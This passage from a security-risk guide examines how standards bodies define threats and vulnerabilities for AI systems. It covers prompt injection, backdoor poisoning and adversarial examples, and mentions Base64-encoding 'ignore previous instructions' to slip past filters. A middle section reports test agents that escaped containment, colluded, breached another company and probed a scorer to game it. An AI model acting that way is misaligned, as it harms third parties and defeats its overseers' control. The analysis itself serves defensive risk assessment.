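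The wording of the standard's scope changed from "failures" to "compromises" during drafting. A 2025 draft offered guidance on "security threats and failures" in AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). By October 2025, an earlier version of IsecT's page used "compromises" in the standard's title but still used "failures" in the abstract. The final draft of June 2026 kept "compromises" in the English title, while the German title still had *Fehlern*, meaning errors (ISO/IEC, 2026). The published scope covers "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems" (ISO/IEC, 2026).

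The new word suits the contents better. A spam filter that lets everything through because of a programming mistake has failed, but few security staff would call it compromised, because a compromise normally implies that somebody got past the system's protection.

ISO/IEC 27090 would give the company a page on prompt injection, the attack in the email assistant example. It would help much less if the assistant sent the contract papers to the wrong colleague because two people had similar names. The company would then need ISO/IEC 27005 or ENISA's list, which also cover mistakes.

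### ETSI's threat agents

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has tried to define how the terms relate as well as what each one means. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) first defines a threat almost as ISO/IEC 27000 does, as a potential cause of an incident that may result in harm. It then breaks a threat into an asset, a threat agent, and an adverse action by that agent on that asset. For the email assistant, these would be the contract correspondence, the outsider and the unauthorised forwarding.

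Requiring each threat entry to specify an asset and an agent helps assessors catch vague entries. "Prompt injection" alone specifies neither, so the assessor has to add both before it counts as a threat. The requirement works less well for a flood, which has no agent in any ordinary sense.

ETSI's specification covers AI as both a target and a threat agent, but its examples of AI on the attacking side are of people using it. In one, fraudsters used AI to imitate a voice and persuaded an employee of an energy company to transfer $240,000. ETSI expected such tools to make attacks more likely to happen and to succeed, but not to change much how much damage each attack does.

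ETSI also limited the work to "weak AI", meaning software for specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks. It expected independent sentience to be at least decades away. But an incident in the summer of 2026 showed that an AI agent doesn't need to be sentient to break into a computer system without being told to.

### An AI agent that causes the harm itself

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. AI agents running on these models had to exploit a weakness in a program and return an answer to prove they had done so. OpenAI intended the agents to stay off the internet, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and limited private data.

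Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, and the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

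Unauthorised access to another company's data is a threat event for NIST, and the breach also falls under the ENISA, ISO/IEC and EU definitions. The threat source is much harder to classify, because OpenAI called the agents' behaviour "dangerous actions that no human directed", while NIST's adversarial category, as the compliance guides describe it, consists of people, organisations and states.

There is a case for calling the incident a structural failure, because the agents were OpenAI's software, running in OpenAI's test environment, and much of what went wrong has an ordinary engineering explanation. During training, the main model had received rewards for some complicated kinds of cheating, which may have made it more likely to cheat later. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during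 the incident came from those 198. The agents had no good way to stop and report that a task was impossible.

OpenAI had also left off protections that it uses elsewhere. Its later tests showed that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If its current monitoring system had been running during the original tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access as early as late May, but the company did not act on the wider problem in time.

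There is also little sign of malice. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, OpenAI built a faulty system, ran it without enough protection and missed the warnings. Calling the agents adversaries would draw attention away from the company that could have prevented the breach.

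There is a case for classing the agents as an adversarial threat source. When they were blocked, they looked for another way round, which a structural source such as a broken cooling unit doesn't do. They also divided the work among themselves. NIST assesses adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and all three apply here. The agents' capability was high, they intended to obtain information about the scorer, and they targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find that information there. For structural sources, NIST assesses only the range of effects, which leaves no place to record that the source will adapt to the defences.

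The lack of malice doesn't necessarily rule out calling the agents adversaries. An assessor would call a burglar an adversary, even though a burglar usually wants money and has no particular wish to hurt the householder. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. In transcripts that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but then weighed this against its goal. Some other agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

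OpenAI's account of its training and safeguards is the only one available, because the outside investigators had no remit to check it. The investigators spent six days at the company and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They had to let OpenAI redact non-public information, but reported no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. Evidence about the agents' aims comes largely from text the models wrote while working on tasks, which may not fully reflect what drives their behaviour. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

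The answer also depends on who is making the assessment. For Hugging Face, the agents were an adversarial source, because it faced a skilled intruder that persisted for days. Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI trained or contained its models, so if it treated the breach as a structural failure at another organization, the closest NIST category would be environmental, which also covers earthquakes and power cuts. That classification would be little help to a security team.

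OpenAI needs both readings, probably as two entries. One would list the agents as a source and rate their capability, aims and targeting as for a human attacker. The other would list the failures in training, containment and monitoring as structural. A careful firm would treat an employee who steals from it in the same way. The employee is an adversary, even though the firm hired them and gave them access, and the firm still has to ask why nobody checked the accounts. The control for the first entry is isolation strong enough to resist a determined intruder, and the controls for the second are better training and people who respond to early warnings.

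The company with the email assistant can apply the same distinction on a smaller scale. If an outsider's hidden instruction makes the assistant forward the contract papers, the outsider is the source of the threat and the assistant is the means. If the assistant forwards them without such an instruction, because sending them would help it finish some other task, the company should name the assistant itself as the source and assume that it may try another route if the first one is blocked.

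## How vulnerability is defined

Security bodies broadly agree that a vulnerability is a weakness, such as a missing update on a payroll server. They differ on what can have a vulnerability, and several of their definitions don't mention the threat that would exploit it.

### What can have a vulnerability

The NIST wording in the table comes from SP 800-30. Both ISO/IEC wordings come from a 2017 post on the mailing list of CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The ISO/IEC 27000 wording is from an edition before 2018. ENISA's glossary entry is taken from CIPedia's *Vulnerability*. The last row comes from *Vulnerability*, a page by CERT/CC, a US centre that helps researchers and suppliers deal with newly found flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products.

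| Document | What has the weakness | What could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30 Revision 1 | An information system, security procedures, internal controls or implementation | A threat source |
| ISO/IEC 27000, before 2018 | An asset or control | One or more threats |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | Software, hardware or an online service | Not stated |
| ENISA's online glossary | A computer system, network, application or protocol | Not stated |
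| NIS 2 Directive | Information and communication technology (ICT) products or services | A cyber threat |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product with digital elements | A cyber threat |
| CERT/CC | Not stated: any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy | Not stated |

Both EU laws use the phrase "weakness, susceptibility or flaw". CIPedia gives a broader definition under the heading "NIS 2", which covers any asset, system, process or control, but the adopted directive mentions only ICT products and services.

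The email assistant has at least three weaknesses. The model tends to follow instructions in text that it should only summarise, the company lets the assistant send mail without approval, and nobody is assigned to check what it has sent. All three are vulnerabilities under NIST's definition, which includes procedures and internal controls. Under the ISO/IEC 27000 wording, the first is a weakness of an asset. The other two are harder to classify because they are missing controls, and a control that doesn't exist can't have a weakness. The assessor has to treat each gap as a weakness of the asset that the control would have protected.

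Under the two EU laws, the model's tendency might count as a flaw in a product or service, but the company's own working arrangements would not. This narrow wording suits rules on how suppliers report and fix flaws, but it would be a poor choice for a company's own risk assessment.

NIST also counts weaknesses beyond the computer system as vulnerabilities, such as poor communication within an agency, dependence on a particular supplier, and an architecture with too little diversity. A company that runs its email assistant, customer chatbot and fraud checks on the same rented model has the last of these, because an attack technique that works on one might work on all three.

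The *vulnerability* page in NIST's online glossary has 18 entries, two of which repeat others word for word. The narrowest covers only an error, flaw or mistake in software. The broadest is "the inability to withstand adversity". The 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009 requires a "known weakness", which would exclude any weakness nobody has found yet. NIST also attributes this wording to SP 800-30, but the definition in SP 800-30 itself does not include the word "known". Assessors should therefore quote SP 800-30 rather than the glossary. Whether the definition includes "known" matters for AI because developers often learn of a model's weaknesses only when someone attacks it.

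The word "weakness" has conflicting definitions too. NIST lists one from a standard on the cybersecurity of road vehicles, "Defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". Another covers only poor coding practices, which excludes anything a model has learned. The road-vehicle definition could include learned behaviour, though whether such behaviour can be a weakness at all is a harder question.

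### Whether a vulnerability needs a threat

Half of the 18 glossary entries define a vulnerability without naming what would exploit it. ENISA's glossary mentions only an undesirable event that compromises security. But the definitions most assessors use, in NIST's SP 800-30 and ISO/IEC 27000, link a vulnerability to a threat.

The threat need not be an attacker. Many of NIST's definitions say "exploited or triggered", which covers accidents. The post to CVE approves of a similar NIST wording but calls the part about accidental triggering unnecessary. That part is useful when the email assistant sends the contract papers to the wrong colleague by mistake. Nobody has exploited anything, but the assistant has a weakness that an ordinary request can trigger.

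If a vulnerability is defined in relation to a threat, the same property can be a vulnerability in one system and not in another. Suppose the company also uses its language model to summarise the minutes of board meetings. The model runs on a computer with no network connection. Only the company secretary can give it documents, and the summary appears on a screen. This copy has the same weights as the one in the email assistant, so it is just as likely to follow an instruction hidden in a document. But an outsider can't plant the instruction, and the program can't send anything to anyone.

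NIST would probably not consider the minutes program vulnerable to outsiders' instructions. Its guide gives the example of an organisation that has no database management system and so is not vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. The comparison is imperfect because the minutes program does contain the part with the weakness.

*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) treats such cases differently. It points out that a program restricting who can send inputs to a model lowers the *risk* from the model's vulnerabilities, so on this view the vulnerabilities are still there. The company would rate the risk as low under either approach, but would list the vulnerability only under this one.

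Keeping the entry seems better, because the weakness becomes exploitable if the company later connects the minutes program to its mail system, even though no weight in the model has changed. NIST calls such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise as an organisation's work, technology and threats change. The Cyber Resilience Act uses a second term, "exploitable vulnerability", which it defines as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. This implies that some vulnerabilities are not exploitable in practice.

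The company can record the difference between the two programs as one of severity. NIST rates severity on five levels, according to how exposed the vulnerability is, how easily someone could exploit it, how much harm could follow and how well existing controls work. The highest level includes vulnerabilities that are exposed, could have severe impacts and have no identifiable remedy. This could well describe the tendency in the email assistant, but the same tendency would rate low in the minutes program.

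Vulnerabilities can also depend on one another. NIST notes that attackers sometimes can't reach one vulnerability until they have exploited another, and recommends analysing them as a set. In the email assistant, the model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text and the assistant's permission to send mail would each matter less without the other.

### Predisposing conditions

Some facts about a system affect its risk without being weaknesses. NIST calls these *predisposing conditions* and defines them as conditions in an organisation, its processes, its systems or their environment that increase or decrease the likelihood that a threat event, once it has begun, will cause harm.

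NIST's guide gives a building in a flood-prone region and a computer with no outside network connection as examples of predisposing conditions. The clearest difference from a vulnerability is that a predisposing condition can make harm less likely, as the second example does, while a vulnerability can only make things worse. Assessors rate a vulnerability by its severity and a predisposing condition by its pervasiveness, meaning how many of the organisation's activities or systems it applies to.

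The guide lists three types:

- **Information-related:** for example, the organisation handles personal data, which it must treat in particular ways.
- **Technical:** for example, a system stands alone, or many users share it over a network.
- **Operational or environmental:** for example, a large number of people have access to a system, or the organisation has vetted them all.

The email assistant's most important predisposing condition is that anyone in the world can write to a company address. Receiving mail from strangers is part of the company's business, so this is not a flaw, but it lets any stranger put text in front of the model. If the assistant read only internal mail, a much smaller and better-known group of people could do so.

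NIST's examples don't quite match its definition. Building on a flood plain makes a flood more likely to reach the site, but the definition concerns what happens after the event has begun. An assessor who estimates the likelihood of an event separately from the likelihood of its consequences should avoid counting the location in both.

The boundary between predisposing conditions and vulnerabilities is also unclear. NIST writes that predisposing conditions can produce vulnerabilities that are hard to correct, such as outdated technology or gaps in backup arrangements. A rough rule is to list something as a vulnerability if a threat source would exploit it, and as a predisposing condition if it is a standing circumstance that makes harm more or less likely. By this rule, a known security flaw in an old mail program is a vulnerability, while a company's need to receive mail is a predisposing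 condition.

### Missing controls and properties of the model

ENISA intended the list of threats in its 2020 report on AI as a starting point for finding vulnerabilities in specific use cases. Those findings would then inform risk assessments for individual sectors. This makes sense because, in the example of the minutes program, the model alone was not enough to tell whether the program was vulnerable.

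A year later, ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) gave a general list of vulnerabilities. ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted an expert group. It then matched vulnerabilities to threats and used the matches to choose 37 security controls. The table below lists eight of the vulnerabilities. The last column is an interpretation, since ENISA did not sort them this way.

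| ENISA's vulnerability | Threat | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| "Lack of detection of abnormal inputs" | Evasion | A missing control |
| "Lack of training based on adversarial attacks" | Evasion | A missing control |
| "Inputs totally controlled by the attacker" | Evasion | A fact about the deployment |
| "No detection of poisoned samples in the training dataset" | Poisoning | A missing control |
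| "Model easy to poison" | Poisoning | A property of the model |
| "The model can allow private information to be retrieved" | Data disclosure | A property of the model |
| "Existing biases in the ML model or in the data" | Failure or malfunction | A property of the model or data |
| "Contract with a low security third party" | Failure or malfunction | A fact about a supplier |

Only about five of the nearly 40 different entries describe the model itself. Most describe something the organisation has failed to do. For example, "Poor access rights management" appears under five threats and would apply equally to a payroll server or a learned model.

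The entries that describe the model are often the least informative. For example, "easy to poison" only restates the risk of poisoning and gives a developer no information about how to test the model. Some other entries are also circular, such as the "existence of several vulnerabilities" in an application that the organisation left out of its security process. The disclosure of sensitive data for training is also listed, but it is an event, so it belongs with the threats.

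Naming a missing control points to a remedy. For "lack of detection of abnormal inputs", the remedy is to install a detector. But this wording can suggest that a detector removes the vulnerability. Kawamoto and colleagues warn that detectors can miss adversarial examples, and recommend detectors only as a secondary measure. ENISA acknowledged that nobody had tested the machine-learning controls on its list in depth.

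Kawamoto and colleagues organise vulnerabilities by asset, following the ISO/IEC 27000 series. Their survey covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers. They trace data backwards through a system to find vulnerable assets, including those an attacker can't access directly. For data poisoning, they find nine vulnerabilities in the data sources, the dataset, the training method and the trained model.

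A company that trains its own spam filter could look for vulnerabilities in the same four places. It might have no process for judging whether the people who supply messages are trustworthy. It might not check the dataset for tampering. Its training method might let a few odd examples influence the filter too much, and it might have no way to remove the effects of poisoning from the finished filter.

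Eight of the nine vulnerabilities begin with "Lack of", and the ninth is a training method that is vulnerable to poisoning. Many of the matching controls supply what is lacking. For example, the control for the lack of a process to evaluate datasets is to evaluate them.

The survey's list for evasion is more helpful because it separates the model from its surroundings. It has three vulnerabilities:

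- no process to detect, clean up or restrict malicious inputs before they reach the model
- a machine-learning component that malfunctions when it receives adversarial examples
- no process to limit what an attacker can observe of the model's outputs and internal workings

The second is a statement that the model has the weakness, regardless of which controls are in place. Kawamoto and colleagues list four controls for it, including training on adversarial examples and testing the model's robustness. They add that no known training method produces a model that behaves correctly on all adversarial examples. An organisation that applies all four controls may therefore still have to keep the entry.

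The survey also links these weaknesses to conventional software flaws. An attacker who wants a model's weights to calculate adversarial examples may first have to exploit such a flaw to break into a server. An assessment of the model alone would miss that first step. The survey dates from January 2023 and does not cover prompt injection, but its three-part list for evasion adapts well to the email assistant. The company could separately assess the input text, the model, and the actions that result.

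### Attacks listed as vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 15, these systems must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article also requires technical solutions for "AI specific vulnerabilities", but neither it nor the Act's list of definitions explains what such a vulnerability is. Instead, Article 15 lists what the solutions have to deal with, where appropriate:

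- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-trained components
- adversarial examples, or "model evasion"
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The first four items are attacks. Only "model flaws" is a weakness, and it is the vaguest item. To comply, a supplier has to work out what makes each attack possible. Listing attacks has some merit in a law, because if researchers discover new weaknesses that allow a known kind of attack, the supplier would still have to deal with them.

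The Act does not name prompt injection, though it might count as an input designed to make the model err. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to get a better score from a hiring system. The applicant has permission to submit a CV but presumably not to manipulate the score, so the phrase "unauthorised third parties" probably covers the applicant. Article 5 uses "vulnerabilities" in its everyday sense. It prohibits certain AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

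The draft Cyber AI Profile has a similar problem, because it treats adversarial input as both a vulnerability and an attack. In all three focus areas, it gives top priority to identifying, validating and recording vulnerabilities in assets. Megas and colleagues write there that AI brings "new classes of vulnerabilities" and give adversarial input as the example. But the line on likelihood and impact lists adversarial input as an attack vector, along with data leakage and data poisoning, and the advice on AI used for defence calls it an attack.

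An adversarial input is an input that an attacker makes and sends. The vulnerability is whatever causes the model to respond to it incorrectly. Megas and colleagues mention something close to this vulnerability in the draft, that AI systems may produce unexpected output when they receive input unlike their training data, but they put it in the line on threats. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026 and could easily improve it by using the terms consistently, especially as NIST asks readers of the preliminary draft to suggest words for its glossary.

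An assessor who lists "adversarial input" or "prompt injection" as a vulnerability has recorded a possible attack without identifying a weakness that someone could fix. For the email assistant, replacing "prompt injection" with the weaknesses it exploits gives at least two entries. One is the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails, which the supplier can reduce through further training. The other is the assistant's permission to send emails without approval, which the company can withdraw the same day.

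## Why learned models fit the definition of vulnerability badly

Once the company withdraws the email assistant's permission to send mail, it can confirm that the change worked and close that entry. It can't close the entry for the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails, because nobody knows how to remove the tendency or which part of the model causes it. Security staff learned to manage vulnerabilities mostly by dealing with mistakes in code, which are easier to find and remove.

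### A missing length check

Suppose the payroll program copies each employee's name from a web form into a space in memory with room for 64 characters, and the programmer forgot to check the length. If someone enters 500 characters, the program writes the extra characters over whatever comes next in memory, which programmers call a buffer overflow. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to make the server run the attacker's commands.

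The mistake has four convenient properties:

- It departs from a specification. The designers allowed for names of up to 64 characters, and the program accepts longer ones.
- It sits at a known place, the line that copies the name.
- The supplier can patch it by adding a check before that line.
- The supplier can test the patch by entering names of 64, 65 and 500 characters. The program should accept only the name with 64.

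A learned model can have a serious weakness with none of these properties.

### Whether the model departs from a specification

An image classifier is a learned model that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" and "cat". Its developer supplies labelled pictures and trains it to get as many labels right as possible, without ever writing down what a dog looks like. That training goal is the nearest thing the model has to a specification. A classifier that labels 95 in 100 new pictures correctly has met the goal well, even if an attacker can make it mislabel many of those 95 with changes too small to see.

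*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that small changes to an input can fool a classifier because it relies on patterns that people can't see but that do help to tell the classes apart. This contradicted a common view among researchers that adversarial examples were aberrations caused by quirks of the training sample or by the huge number of values in a picture.

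They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes, *y* = +1 for dogs and *y* = −1 for cats, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that the sign of *f*(*x*) tends to match the class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change *δ* to every picture. Training for accuracy rewards only usefulness, so the classifier also learns non-robust features, which improve its accuracy until an attacker manipulates them.

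To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels no longer matched what a person would see:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a standard set of photographs.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. A picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They altered the picture very slightly so that the classifier would answer "cat". A person would still see a dog.
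4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on the altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

They chose each target at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the fixed rule, they relabelled every dog as "cat", for example, so anything the new classifier learned from visible shapes would lead it to the wrong answer. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

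| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, and a person who had studied only the fixed-rule pictures would get almost everything wrong. The new classifiers did much better because the tiny alterations contained real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues also used a classifier that resisted attacks to build pictures containing mainly robust features. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier that was much harder to fool than usual.

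"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) concludes that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The classifier meets its training objective but fails by a standard of similarity that people take for granted and its developers never included in that objective.

A developer can add that standard by requiring *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*), where *f* is now the whole classifier, for every change *δ* smaller than some limit *ε*. But somebody has to choose the limit and how to measure a change, and attackers don't have to respect either choice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on learned models and defences against them, describes a commercial detector of fake login pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found that 100 were adversarial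 examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, which a requirement limited to tiny changes in each pixel would not cover.

Other researchers have since qualified the 2019 result. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that visible features could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. That objection doesn't apply to the fixed rule, where visible features indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

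In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They tested four training methods, three of which learn from pictures without labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features alone gave at least 79% of the accuracy of full pictures under every method, while non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one training method. They also found that the supposedly robust pictures did not produce robust models under the other methods, and concluded that the weakness lies in both the data and the model.

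An adversarial example that exploits a blind spot in one model's weights may do nothing to another model, but one that exploits a shared non-robust feature can fool models from different suppliers, because they have probably learned the same pattern. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this when they trained five types of classifier on the fixed-rule pictures. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from these pictures. A bank that uses a second supplier's model to check the first model's reading of a cheque therefore gets some protection, but probably less than it expects.

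### Where the weakness of a poisoned model is

An engineer can point to the line of code that causes a buffer overflow. A weakness created by data poisoning is harder to locate, even though somebody put it there deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, helps explain why.

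The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text grows with model size, at about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with the trigger. Here, the model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

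Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, including repeats and some with half or double the standard amount of text. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the increase exceeded 200 in models that had seen 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

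The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and 13 billion weights is small for a commercial language model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did poison that later stage directly, and the trigger then made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

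An assessor could locate the weakness in the data, in the weights or in the process that collected the data. The 250 documents are easy to identify once somebody has found them, but deleting them does not remove the backdoor from a model that has already trained on them. That backdoor is in the weights, and no one can list which of the 13 billion numbers produce it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that customers may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source software. The collection process is the easiest to describe, because developers take text from public websites that strangers can edit. Large datasets often consist of links to files on other people's servers, so no single organisation controls what they contain.

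It is probably best to record two attacks in sequence. In the first, someone plants documents, and the vulnerability is a collection process that accepts them unchecked. In the second, someone types the trigger, and the vulnerability is the backdoor in the weights, which is also the harm from the first attack. Separating the two attacks also helps to assign the work, because the people who assemble the data can improve the checks, while only someone with access to the weights can retrain the model. A company that rents the model can do neither, but it can question the supplier and limit what actions the model's output can cause.

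The email assistant's model follows the outsider's hidden instruction with the same learned ability that it uses to follow the employee's request, and the company is paying for that ability. There is no poisoned document to find, and even a complete map of the weights might show no separate part that handles instructions from outsiders.

### Fixes that weaken an attack but don't end it

Adding a length check takes away nothing an honest user wants, but defences for learned models nearly always have drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues consider only three types of defence against adversarial examples to have held up well.

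In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. Training on stronger attacks makes the model more resistant, but the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, and generating the examples takes a lot of computation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss of accuracy is expected, because the model has to give up patterns that help it predict correctly.

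Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter that answer, but usually only for some inputs. Formal verification, which proves properties of the model mathematically, is slow, supports a limited set of operations and does not yet scale to the largest models.

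Developers can try to counter poisoning by cleaning the data before training or by training in a way that limits the influence of odd examples. If a model already has a backdoor, further training on clean text may help. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, in a way they could not explain.

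*Prompt injection*, the attack on the email assistant, resembles an older attack called SQL injection, for which programmers do have a complete fix. Suppose a website has a search box for customers' names, and its program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor can type a name followed by a second command that deletes the customer table, and the database will run both commands. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately. The database never treats the contents of the gap as a command.

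In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Current language models only predict the next token from all the text so far, and have no internal boundary between instructions and data for a programmer to enforce. David C describes the usual defences, such as training a model to prefer the operator's instructions, as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

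He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but he thinks it will always be possible to confuse a language model about whose instructions it is following.

David C's post argues from how the models work, without an experiment of its own, and he words the main claim cautiously. A future model with separate channels for instructions and data might prove him wrong. Vassilev and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about models in use today from a review of published defences. They find that current defences against prompt injection do not fully protect against every technique, and they advise designers to assume that an attack is possible wherever a model reads text from untrusted sources.

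A filter that blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is a particularly weak defence, because attackers can rephrase the instruction endlessly. They can also write it in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and ask the model to decode it. In its post, the NCSC advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompts can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves prompts that an attacker could find. Such training can still help, because finding the right prompt may take more skill or time than most attackers have.

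### Why passing a test proves less

The supplier of the payroll program needs only a few tests because the new check puts every name longer than 64 characters through the same comparison and rejects it. If the program rejects names of 65 and 500 characters, an engineer who has read the line of code can be confident that it also rejects a name of 317.

A tester of a learned model can't reason this way, because the model may give different answers to two nearly identical inputs. The tester can't try every possible input either. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker may raise or lower each value by one step or leave it alone, there are 3 to the power of 3,072 possible versions of the picture, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

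Researchers test a defence by attacking it, and the result depends on how good the attacks are. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences by designing attacks for each one. Vassilev and colleagues, who report both cases, say that a defence often looks very powerful until someone tries an attack that the defence's inventors did not foresee. They recommend that inventors try seriously to break their own defences, but admit that this is difficult and takes a lot of time.

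A tester checking for a backdoor may not know what to look for. Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned models on phrases similar but not identical to the trigger, and the models behaved normally, as they did without any trigger. An ordinary test of the models' abilities would therefore have raised no suspicion, and even a close guess at the trigger would probably have failed to reveal the backdoor.

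Retraining can also affect behaviour that the developers meant to leave alone. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to measure a new defence's effects on accuracy, fairness and other properties together, because improving one may worsen another. They add that new attacks or later changes to the model can make test results out of date. A test report from last year is of little use for a model that its supplier updates every few weeks.

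### The case for keeping the existing definitions

Despite these difficulties, a learned tendency can still meet the usual definitions of a vulnerability. NIST's SP 800-30 requires a weakness that a threat source could exploit. It does not require a mistake in code, a written specification, a known location or a fix. The EU's phrase "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" is wider still, and "susceptibility" describes the email assistant's problem well. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, which covers any weakness in an AI system that someone could exploit to cause undesired effects, such as wrong predictions or privacy leaks.

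Assessors have long listed weaknesses that nobody could patch. For example, staff can be too helpful to a caller who claims to be from the IT department. Nobody specified this tendency, there is no single place where an engineer could fix it, and training reduces it without removing it. Security teams still record it and plan around it, for instance by requiring two employees to approve a large payment. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of simulated attacks on AI and on conventional systems, contrasts the slow progress on adversarial examples with the small code changes that fix many ordinary flaws. But it notes that conventional systems also have some long-lived vulnerabilities that nobody can patch. NIST's highest severity level includes vulnerabilities with no identifiable remedy.

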